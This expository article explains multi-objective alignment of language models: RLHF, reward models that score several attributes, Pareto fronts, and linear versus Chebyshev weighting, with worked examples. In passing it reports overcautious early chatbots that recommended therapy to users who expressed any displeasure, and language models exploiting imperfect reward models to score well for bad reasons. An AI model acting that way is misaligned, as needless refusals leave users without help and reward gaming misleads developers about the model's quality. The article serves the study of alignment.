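# Vector-valued reward models and user-selected tradeoffs in language model alignment

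## Training a language model toward several goals at once

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer. Chatbot developers use these scores in training, adjusting the language model until its answers score well. The score is usually a single number that combines qualities such as helpfulness, caution and brevity in proportions the developer has fixed. A vector-valued reward model returns a separate number for each quality, which makes it possible to choose the proportions later, even while the language model is in use. Researchers call this approach multi-objective alignment, and much of its vocabulary comes from older research on decisions with several goals, in fields such as transport planning and robot control.

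### Human feedback and the single score

After its initial training on web text, a language model continues a text rather than answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which two models were prompted with the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave the name, then continued with state governors, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI had tuned further, gave only the name and the dates of the two terms.

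Part of that tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert divides into three steps. Developers first train the model to answer questions by imitating examples, then fit a reward model to human judgments, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third. Leading models now go through many more rounds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but RLHF remains the main way to instil qualities that no program can check.

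The raters who supply the judgments do not hand out scores. They see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. To get from picks to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a rater picks y₁ over y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from a simple picture of the rater, who perceives each answer's score with some random error added and picks whichever looks higher. Only the gap between the scores matters. Adding five points to every answer changes no prediction,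 so a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a small added layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. Developers train it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all comparisons.

The last step has a built-in hazard. The reward model only approximates what raters want, and a language model trained hard enough against it will find answers that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the language model as it stood before this step. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the same probability under the reference model. Training then looks for the π that maximizes

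average of r(x, y) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The term D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that π produces. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as π favours answers that the reference model would seldom give. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, which limits how far it can change to increase its reward. The value of β varies a good deal in practice. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic set β to 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

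This problem has an exact solution, which Zeng's tutorial also states:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

In the best model, each answer's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with its score, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. If one answer scores β higher than another, its odds relative to the other increase by a factor of e, about 2.7. Two answers with the same score keep the same relative odds as before. An answer that the reference model would never give still has zero probability, whatever its score.

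Developers cannot compute the solution directly, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text. They approximate it by sampling answers, scoring them and adjusting the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, relies on the sum canceling out in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. It trains the language model directly on the raters' choices, with no separate reward model.

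### One prompt, three answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how thieves steal modern cars without the key. Answer A lists the equipment and the steps. Answer B describes the methods in general terms and explains how owners can protect themselves. Answer C declines in one sentence. The scores below are invented for illustration, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
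|---|---|---|---|
| A: full instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| B: general overview | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| C: flat refusal | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

A reward model that weights the two qualities equally gives A and C the same score, so it rates a manual for car theft and a refusal to discuss it as equally good. Suppose the reference model gives A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. In the exact solution with β at 0.1, training on the average raises B to 66% and lowers A to 24% and C to 10%. The overview becomes more likely, as it should, but because A and C have the same score, the model is still two and a half times as likely to give the instructions as to refuse.

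The tension also appears in real data. Bai and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke the model, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer. Reward models fitted to only one set did far worse than chance on the other. A reward model that had learned nothing about harm would have scored about 50% on the harm comparisons, so a score well below that means that what it learned about helpfulness led it to prefer more harmful answers.

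Reward models fitted to a mixture of both sets did much better, especially the large ones. When the researchers raised the weight on the harmlessness comparisons from one to ten, a reward model with 13 million parameters lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, and one with 52 billion lost 1.5%. They suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, some of the apparent conflict comes from models mistaking one kind of request for the other, and that part will disappear as models improve. The car-theft question is a harder case, because one answer to it is more useful and another is safer.

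Early versions of their language models were also too cautious, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. By scoring helpfulness and harmlessness prompts separately, the team traced this to models that had overshot on harmlessness and lagged on helpfulness, probably because a stock refusal is easy to learn. They partly corrected the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

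### Vector rewards, dominance and the Pareto front

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects to the single score on principle, because it assumes that complex normative judgments fit on one dimension. The alternative is to keep the scores in the table's first two columns separate. Each quality that gets its own score is called an objective, and the list of an answer's scores is its vector reward, which is (0.9, 0.1) for A, (0.6, 0.7) for B and (0.1, 0.9) for C.

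Unlike single numbers, lists of numbers cannot always be ranked from worst to best. One answer dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. None of the three answers dominates another, because each step down the table gains harmlessness and loses helpfulness. If the flat refusal scored only 0.7 for harmlessness, the overview would dominate it, since the two would tie on harmlessness and the overview would be more helpful. Nobody who cared only about these two objectives would then have a reason to prefer the refusal.

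An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no attainable outcome dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes. All three answers are on the front with the scores in the table, but only A and B are on it with the altered score. The same definitions apply to whole models, whose scores are averages over many prompts.

The combinations of scores a model can attain depend on how it is trained and on the prompt. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, point out that better data, a better starting model or a better algorithm could improve on any front found so far, so in practice a front is specific to a training procedure. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) traces the conflict between objectives largely to the prompts, which limit the combinations of scores that any answer can reach. The most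 helpful answer to a question about the boiling point of water, for example, is also completely harmless, so the two objectives don't conflict.

Where there is something to trade, the scores alone cannot settle it. As Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, a choice among undominated options needs further information about priorities. A scalarization supplies it: a rule that turns a vector reward into one number. The most common is the linear rule, which multiplies each score by an objective weight and adds up the results:

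r_w(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + w_M r_M(x, y).

Here M is the number of objectives, and the objective weights w₁ to w_M are non-negative and sum to one. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, A scores 0.74, B 0.62 and C 0.26. With the weights swapped, A scores 0.26, B 0.68 and C 0.74. B, the overview, ranks first only if the weight on helpfulness is between about 0.29 and 0.67.

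The rest of the training can stay the same. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) formulates the multi-objective problem by replacing the single reward with the weighted sum and keeping the same drift penalty. In the car-theft example, with the same reference model and β, the helpful setting produces a model that gives the instructions 84% of the time. The cautious setting produces one that refuses 54% of the time, offers the overview 45% and gives the instructions about 1%.

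*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) compares how two versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, responded to the same sexually explicit request after training with different objective weights. The version trained with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness refused outright, while the version trained with equal weights declined to write anything explicit but offered a romantic scene instead.

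Machine-learning researchers use the word "weight" both for the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts and for the importance of an objective. Rame and colleagues use the first sense when they average the weights of several networks, while Liu and colleagues use the second. Below, the numbers inside the network are always called parameters, written θ, and the numbers that express importance are always called objective weights, written w.

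### Before training or at use

In the examples so far, the developer sets the tradeoff before training, and the finished model applies it everywhere. Scoring each goal separately does not by itself change this. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave answers to safety-related prompts separate helpfulness and safety scores, each between 0 and 1, and multiplied the two, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) report in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. A clearly unsafe answer therefore gets zero reward, however helpful it is. A safe refusal can still get a substantial reward, because the helpfulness score also gives credit for explaining the refusal and suggesting alternatives. This rule is a nonlinear scalarization chosen by OpenAI, and ChatGPT users who wanted a different balance could not change it.

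The other possibility is to leave w open until someone uses the model. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a transport authority that wants both short journeys and low pollution, and pays for its pollution with credits whose price changes daily. Working out a new plan every morning may be too slow, so the authority can prepare a set of plans in advance that includes the best one for any price, then pick from the set once the day's price is known. Sometimes there is no price. If a faster rail line would spoil a beautiful view, the planners may be unable to put a number on the loss but still be able to choose between finished plans.

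Users of a language model can state the tradeoff they want in a sentence. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train one model to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", placed before the user's question. Liu and colleagues observe that users often struggle to choose these numbers, for example when they want advice on a sensitive political topic. They add a small network that predicts suitable objective weights from the prompt, so the network rather than the user sets the tradeoff at the time of use. A company that builds a product on someone else's model could also make this choice for its customers by fixing w for all of them.

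Much of the interest in choosing tradeoffs after training comes from the fact that people hold different values. Rame and colleagues object that fixing a tradeoff before training leaves the decision to engineers. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, see separate objectives as a natural way to represent several values at once and to adjust the balance for each person. But whoever sets the weights w at the time of use is weighting objectives that a developer chose, scored by reward models that a developer fitted to particular raters' judgments. It is an open question whether this arrangement respects plural values or only moves one decision to someone else. It is also doubtful whether any set of weights can represent the values of a person who finds two options incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

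## Reward models that score several attributes

A multi-attribute reward model learns to score answers from ratings that people or language models gave for one quality at a time. Each quality, called an attribute, supplies one objective, and the objective weights apply to the scores. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes this process in detail and presents 37,120 rated answers that NVIDIA released for use with SteerLM, a method for training language models to follow requested attribute values.

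### What the raters do

About 200 raters in the United States, hired through the data company Scale AI, took a training course and then a test on 35 sample answers. They gave each answer five whole-number ratings from 0 to 4, without comparing it with other answers to the same prompt. Rating answers separately saves work when a prompt has many answers, because four answers need four sets of ratings but make six pairs to compare.

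The instructions include a worked example whose prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. One answer just copies the passage's opening sentence. The other two are good summaries, and one of them uses slightly harder language.

| Attribute | 0 means | 4 means | Copied sentence | Harder summary | Easier summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses what the user wanted | Fully meets the request | 0 | 4 | 4 |
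| Correctness | Entirely wrong or irrelevant | Accurate and complete | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | A child could follow it | An expert could have written it | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Verbosity | As short as possible | Long and detailed | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Higher scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence are always better, but scores for complexity and verbosity only describe the answer. An expert may want a complexity score of 4 and a beginner a score of 1. Dominance and the Pareto front assume that higher is better on every objective, so they apply to verbosity only after someone decides whether length counts for or against an answer.

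Raters often disagree about how to score an answer. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each answer and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was initially 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.17 for coherence. They clarified the instructions, added raters where the first three disagreed, kept the three closest ratings and removed raters who often disagreed with the others. They also dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. In all, they and Scale AI discarded about half of the annotations. Kappa rose to 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness, but only to 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for coherence and complexity.

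This filtering gives the network more consistent ratings to learn from. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters can disagree because they have different preferences or because someone misunderstood the task. The remaining ratings therefore omit some of the differences between people that user-selected tradeoffs are meant to accommodate.

### One network, five scores

The network is almost the same as for a single score. It reads the prompt and the answer and arrives at an internal state h(x, y), a list of several thousand numbers. A single-score reward model multiplies these by one list of coefficients and adds up the results. A five-attribute model has five such lists, which form the columns of a matrix V:

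(r₁, …, r₅) = Vᵀh(x, y).

Training adjusts V and the rest of the network to minimize the average squared distance between the predicted scores and the raters' scores. If the raters gave a 4 for helpfulness and the network predicts 3.5, that attribute adds 0.25 to the squared distance. The last step computes all five scores from the same internal state, so none of them can reflect information that the state lacks.

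NVIDIA built its largest reward model of this kind, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by replacing the output layer of a 340-billion-parameter language model and training the result on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs of answers. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) explains that NVIDIA used several attributes because such models are better at telling real helpfulness from irrelevant features such as length. A single-score model can learn to reward length because longer answers are often more helpful. Training on verbosity as its own target pushes the network to represent length and quality separately.

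In June 2024 the model led RewardBench, a test of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. It scored the better answer higher 92.0% of the time, averaged over four categories. The quality of the ratings mattered greatly. A smaller model, Llama 3 70B, scored 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer data and 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2.

To rank answers, the five scores have to become one. When Wang and colleagues used the 70B reward model to train language models, they combined its scores with a fixed rule:

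0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

The objective weights, rescaled to sum to one, are about 0.34, 0.42 and 0.24, with zero for complexity and verbosity. With the ratings in the table, the copied sentence scores 2.6 and both summaries score 7.6, the maximum. These scores don't reflect the one difference that raters saw between the summaries, which would matter to a reader who wanted plain language. The team chose the weights that best separated the better from the worse answers on RewardBench prompts, and users of the trained models had no part in the choice.

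### A gate that sets the objective weights

A fixed rule gives the attributes the same weights for a mathematics problem and a question about explosives. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses a second network to choose the weights for each prompt. Its reward model, ArmoRM, has 8 billion parameters and scores answers on 19 objectives taken from eight datasets.

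HelpSteer's ratings run from 0 to 4, the UltraFeedback dataset's run from 1 to 10, and a safety dataset only marks answers as safe or unsafe, so the team rescaled everything to run from 0 to 1. Since most answers had ratings from only one dataset, they computed the error on those ratings and ignored the attributes that had none. They also kept nearly identical attributes separate, so ArmoRM has one helpfulness score based on HelpSteer's American raters and another based on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback.

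ArmoRM is built on an existing reward model that had learned from comparisons to give a single score. Its training froze that network and fitted only a new last layer of about 78,000 parameters, which produces useful scores for 19 objectives from the network's internal state.

The second network, called the gate, reads the prompt but not the answer. It outputs 19 non-negative numbers that sum to one, g₁(x) to g₁₉(x), and the final score is

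R(x, y) = g₁(x)r′₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x)r′₁₉(x, y).

The r′ᵢ are scores adjusted for verbosity. Most of the original scores rose with verbosity, so any non-negative combination of them would have favoured long answers. To correct this, the builders subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective, r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ·r_verbosity, and chose each λᵢ so that the adjusted score no longer correlated with verbosity on UltraFeedback. The gate's output does not show the whole tradeoff, because the adjustment adds a penalty on verbosity with weight Σᵢ gᵢ(x)λᵢ, which changes from prompt to prompt.

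The builders trained the gate on about a million comparisons so that the answers raters had chosen would tend to get the higher total score. They intended it to put more weight on safety when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, and more on helpfulness when a user asks for help with mathematics.

The gate's outputs are objective weights, set before anyone compares two answers. The gate works much like the small network in *Preference Orchestrator*, which also predicts weights from the prompt. When a developer uses ArmoRM to train a chatbot, the weights influence the chatbot's behaviour, but the user does not see them. They reflect the balance that past raters tended to strike on similar prompts, and a user who prefers a different balance has no way to change them. A developer with access to the 19 scores could replace the gate's weights with others, which is impossible with a single-score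 model.

On a version of RewardBench that includes some older test sets, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for a single-score model of the same size and 89.3 for NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model. Most of the gain over the single-score model came from reasoning problems and from choices between two good answers, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly. The comparison does not show how much the gate contributed, because the team did not test the same 19 scores with fixed weights.

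*reward-lens* (2026) compares ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward, a single-score model of similar size, by tracking how the score gap between two answers builds up through each network's 32 layers. In Skywork-Reward, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through, regardless of the quality being compared. In ArmoRM, it reached half its final size earlier on average, and the point varied much more from pair to pair. The paper attributes the difference to ArmoRM's gate and multiple scores, though the two models also had different training data.

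### Ratings and comparisons

ArmoRM's last layer was trained on ratings and its gate on comparisons. Comparisons determine only the gaps between scores for answers to the same prompt, so a 4 on one prompt may be no better than a 2 on another. Ratings tie scores to written descriptions, so a 3 for helpfulness means "mostly helpful" on every prompt. This makes the weight on each attribute easier to interpret, because the instructions to raters describe what one more point means.

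Turning ratings into comparisons loses information, since a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 then looks the same as a pair rated 2 and 3. But ratings are coarse, so two answers can get the same rating even when raters prefer one of them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons for the answers already rated in HelpSteer2. Raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

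Ratings and comparisons worked about equally well for training reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The best ratings model scored 93.0 on RewardBench and the best comparisons model scored 92.7. The team then trained a model first on helpfulness ratings and then on comparisons, giving more weight to pairs where raters had a strong preference. This model scored 93.7, which rose to 94.1 after the team moved its parameters further in the direction they had changed during the second stage.

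The model that scored 93.0 was trained on helpfulness alone, while one trained on all five attributes scored 92.4. The extra attributes did not make this model better at picking the preferred answer, so the reason to include them is that they let people inspect and adjust the tradeoff. For NVIDIA's next large dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) dropped the attribute ratings and asked raters which answer was better, by how much, and why.

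Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one network on both comparisons and attribute ratings. The network feeds two output layers, one for a single score and one for a score per attribute. Training minimizes the sum of the comparison error for the single score and the squared error for the attribute scores. The two datasets need not share prompts, which is useful because comparisons are plentiful and good attribute ratings are scarce.

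They prove two theorems about this setup. The first assumes that the network's internal states are bounded and vary in every direction, and that the attribute scores taken together tend to rise with the single score. Under these assumptions, once both output layers are optimal, the average attribute score of any answer is at least c times its single score, minus a constant ε. The guarantee covers only the average, so an answer can score high overall and still be very poor on one attribute. Also, when both scores are bounded, a large enough ε always satisfies the inequality, so the theorem is informative only if ε is small.

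By the second theorem, joint training with enough data gives a lower expected squared error for both output layers than training either one alone, because each dataset helps estimate the shared parameters. The proof relies on one setting of those parameters being correct for both datasets, which is doubtful if the people who made the comparisons and the people who gave the ratings valued different things.

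Joint training produced large gains, especially in the attribute scores. With Mistral 7B as the starting model, 40,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings, it raised the RewardBench accuracy of the averaged attribute scores from 66.0 to 79.9. The single score also improved, from 64.2 to 71.0 in a test with the smaller Gemma 2B. With an ArmoRM-style gate, the 7B model reached 89.0, just above the 88.8 of NVIDIA's 70B model, and an 8B version matched ArmoRM's 90.4 with far less data. But with a larger set of comparisons and ratings from GPT-4, the 7B model's accuracy in one category, choices between two good answers, fell from 65.1 to 61.0.

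Zhang and colleagues also trained language models against these reward models, using prompts unlike those the reward models had seen. They scored the results with a separate reward model that stood in for human judgment. With joint training, these separate scores kept rising along with the scores the language models were trained to raise. The separate scores stalled or fell in at least one test for several older methods.

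### Where the scores run together

A separate correctness score is useful only if it tracks correctness. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The benchmark pairs right and wrong answers in chat, safety, mathematics and code, and gives each answer in three versions: short, long, and long with formatting. In mathematics and code, the same language model wrote both the right and wrong answers, so they look much alike.

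Ideally, the correctness score would depend only on whether the answer is right, and the verbosity score only on its length. The correctness scores separated good answers from bad ones on safety prompts, but in mathematics and code the scores of right and wrong answers largely overlapped. The model picked the right answer 87.5% of the time in safety, 59.8% in mathematics and 59.4% in code, compared with 50% for guessing.

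Liu and colleagues conclude that the model has difficulty separating correctness from other factors. A simpler possible explanation for the overlap alone is that the model could not distinguish correct mathematics from incorrect. NVIDIA had also removed prompts containing code from HelpSteer2 because its raters lacked the expertise to judge them. Varying the style gives better evidence of entanglement. Across all subjects, accuracy was 71.4% when the two answers had the same style and 56.1% when the wrong one was longer or more heavily formatted. Skywork-Reward scored 46.6% in the second condition, so the separate attributes may have helped NVIDIA's model, but that model is also more than 40 times as large.

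These figures describe models from 2024, and accuracy on the benchmark has risen since. Joint training raised the accuracy of the Mistral model's averaged attribute scores from 52.0% to 64.4%. For the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, NVIDIA recruited raters with science degrees and experience in software engineering. The best reward model trained on it reached 82.4%, against an earlier record of 70.1%. That model gives only a single score, so its result doesn't show how accurate a newer model's correctness score would remain when length changes.

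Overall accuracy can also hide which attributes a model has learned. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze existing reward models and trained small classifiers on their internal states to predict an answer's harmlessness and HelpSteer's five attributes. No model ranked near the top on all six. In the easier, two-label version of the test, a model based on Llama 3.1 8B reached 90.9% on harmlessness and 72.6% on correctness, while one based on Gemma 2B reached 54.5% and 74.5%.

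Some of the columns provide little information about the models. Several unrelated models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, probably because about 91% of the test answers had the same label and the classifiers predicted it every time. Even a successful classifier shows only that the network contains information about an attribute, and the reward may not depend on that information.

Objective weights give users less control when the scores overlap. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94, so moving weight from one to the other will rarely change which answer scores highest. And if a correctness score partly reflects length, a user who asks for more correctness may get longer answers.

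### Who wrote the list

NVIDIA's researchers chose HelpSteer's five attributes partly because answers in an earlier dataset were sometimes inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or too long. They call the list "not exhaustive", and they left out creativity and humour, which the earlier dataset had included, because these help with some tasks and hinder others. Helpfulness is one of the five, and in their data the other four together account for 73% of the variation in its ratings. The rest comes from qualities not on the list and from inconsistency between raters.

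Wang and colleagues also note that their ratings probably reflect what people in the United States consider helpful. HelpSteer2 again used only American raters. HelpSteer3-Preference drew on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, but they gave overall preferences rather than rating the five attributes.

*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) reuses HelpSteer2's five attributes to define the different preferences that a model should be able to adapt to. ArmoRM's 19 objectives are whatever its eight source datasets happened to measure. Five concern computer code, and none concerns warmth, political balance or respect for a user's religion.

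## What a weighted sum can and cannot select

The linear rule, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_M r_M, fits some choices exactly. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mining company choosing among sites that yield different amounts of several minerals. If the weights are proportional to the day's prices per kilo, the weighted sum ranks the sites by revenue. Each extra kilo of a mineral adds the same amount to the total, however much the company already has. Qualities of an answer have no market price, and it is less clear that they add up this way.

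If every objective weight is positive, the outcome with the highest weighted sum is always Pareto-optimal. The proof takes two lines:

1. Suppose y has the highest sum but some attainable y′ dominates it, so rᵢ(y′) ≥ rᵢ(y) for every i, with a strict inequality for at least one.
2. Multiplying by the positive wᵢ and adding up gives Σwᵢrᵢ(y′) > Σwᵢrᵢ(y), so y did not have the highest sum after all.

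If a weight is zero, a weighted sum can select an outcome that is not Pareto-optimal. For example, if only the first objective counts, outcomes (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) tie, and the rule may return (1, 0) even though (1, 0.5) dominates it. Such an outcome is only weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative is better on every objective.

### An outcome that no weights select

The converse is false because some Pareto-optimal outcomes never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot to explain a blood test. Answer A is thorough but too technical to follow. Answer B is easy to read but leaves out nearly everything. Answer C covers the main points in fairly plain language. Their invented scores for thoroughness and readability are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.4, 0.4).

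None of the three dominates another, so all are Pareto-optimal. With weight w on thoroughness and 1 − w on readability, A's total is w, B's is 1 − w and C's is 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so C never has the highest total. As the patient moves w from 0 to 1, the choice stays at B until w reaches 0.5 and then switches to A.

A graph with one axis per objective shows why. Outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and maximizing the sum means pushing that line outward as far as it can go while still touching an attainable outcome. Changing w tilts the line. At any tilt, the last outcome it touches is A or B, because C lies on the inner side of the segment that joins them. The overview in the car-theft example lay on the outer side of the corresponding segment, so a range of weights selected it. Researchers call an outcome "supported" if some weighted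 sum selects it, and a front with a dent like the one at C "non-convex" or "concave".

The drift penalty makes the switch from B to A gradual, but if the reference model gives each answer a third of the time, C is still never the most likely answer. With β at 0.1, the exact solution gives C about 16% of the time at equal weights and less often at any other weights.

People can have good reasons to want such an outcome. In a variant of the mining example, the owner prefers a site with both minerals because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. If that site holds too little of each, no set of prices gives it the highest total value. Roijers and colleagues conclude that the owner must be using a nonlinear rule, knowingly or not.

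### The Chebyshev rule

The best-known nonlinear alternative starts from an ideal point z, which lists the best attainable score on each objective even if no single outcome attains them all. The Chebyshev rule measures how far an outcome falls short of the ideal on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by its objective weight, and judges the outcome by the largest result. It selects the outcome that minimizes

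maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − rᵢ).

Here the ideal point is (1, 1). At equal weights, A matches the ideal on thoroughness and falls short by 1 on readability, so its largest weighted shortfall is 0.5. B's is also 0.5. C falls short by 0.6 on both, so its largest weighted shortfall is only 0.3 and it wins. C wins for any w between 0.375 and 0.625, while B wins below that range and A wins above it.

Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, use the rule to train classifiers that are both accurate and fair. They note that with suitable weights the rule can select any Pareto-optimal outcome, even on a dented front, but that it may also return outcomes that are only weakly Pareto-optimal. If we add an answer D = (0.4, 0.5) to the example, D dominates C, yet the two tie at equal weights because both have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.3. Roijers and colleagues' version breaks such ties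 by adding a small multiple of the sum of all the weighted shortfalls. That sum is 0.6 for C and 0.55 for D, so D wins the tie.

The linear and Chebyshev rules are the two ends of one family, as *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) notes. One way to write this family is to raise each weighted shortfall to the power p, add the results and take the p-th root. At p = 1 this gives the same ranking as the weighted sum, and as p grows, the ranking depends increasingly on the largest shortfall. In the blood-test example with equal weights, C overtakes A and B once p exceeds about 1.36, which is only a mild departure from the linear rule.

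The Chebyshev rule's advantage over a weighted sum disappears when the objectives barely conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses the rule to automatically improve the software around an AI agent. In one of its tests, the Pareto front held two versions of the software early on, but by the end a single version was best on both objectives.

The guarantee also does not mean that a learning algorithm will find the outcomes in a dent. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested the linear and Chebyshev rules on a game in which a submarine seeks valuable treasure in few moves. The game has ten Pareto-optimal routes on a dented front. Over 11 settings of the objective weights, the linear rule found only the two extreme routes and the Chebyshev rule found three. The linear rule did better in a second game with three objectives. One known obstacle is that Chebyshev scores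 do not add up over a sequence of steps. Two steps that earn (0, 3) and (3, 0) together reach an ideal point of (3, 3), though each scores poorly by itself.

### Averages and single answers

Defenders of the weighted sum can reply that a language model's answers are partly random. A model that gives A half the time and B half the time has average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which dominate C's (0.4, 0.4). Judged by averages, C is not on the Pareto front, so the weighted sum loses nothing by missing it. Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*, make the general point that random mixtures dominate any option in a dent in the front, and that a weighted sum is enough where such mixtures are acceptable.

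*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma et al., 2024) proves a version of this for a language model that takes the objective weights as input. The proof assumes that the model can produce any probability distribution over answers and that training finds the true maximum for every w. Given any two models, a third can behave like the first with probability p and like the second otherwise. Its average scores then lie on the segment between theirs, so the set of attainable averages is convex. A straight line, or a flat surface for more than two objectives, can touch a convex set at any Pareto-optimal point without cutting into the set, and its tilt gives the objective weights that select that point.

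The proof treats the mixture's scores as exactly the average of the two models' scores. With the drift penalty included, they are at least that high. Suppose the reference model gives A and B half the time each. A model that always gives A or always gives B incurs a penalty of 0.69β, but the even mixture matches the reference and has no penalty. The theorem's conclusion still holds because the correction can only raise the mixture's scores.

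The assumption about training is harder to meet, since developers only approximate the maximum. The theorem also guarantees less control than it may seem to. Without a drift penalty, A, B and every mixture of the two tie at w = 0.5, so the weights do not select the even mixture over the others.

More importantly for a user, the theorem is about averages, and every answer from the even mixture is still one-sided. The table compares the two readings at equal weights. A higher weighted sum and a lower shortfall are better.

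| What the model gives | Average scores | Weighted sum | Chebyshev shortfall of the average | Average Chebyshev shortfall per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always B | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A or B, half the time each | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The linear rule gives the same result whether one applies it to the average scores or to each answer before averaging, but the Chebyshev rule selects the mixture in the first case and C in the second.

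The right order depends on how people experience the outcomes. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) compares two commuters. One has a flexible employer, so early arrivals make up for late ones and the average journey matters. The other is fined for each late arrival, so every journey needs to be on time. The guide adds that patients would probably object to a treatment plan that picks their medicines at random, however good its average results.

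Like the second commuter, the patient with the blood test gets only one answer, and it doesn't help them that someone else got the opposite kind. A developer may reasonably care about some averages across millions of conversations, such as how much computing power long answers use. But an unnecessary refusal to one user does not undo a dangerous answer to another. The graphs in research papers usually plot averages over many prompts, so a front can look smooth even if the answers at every point on it are one-sided.

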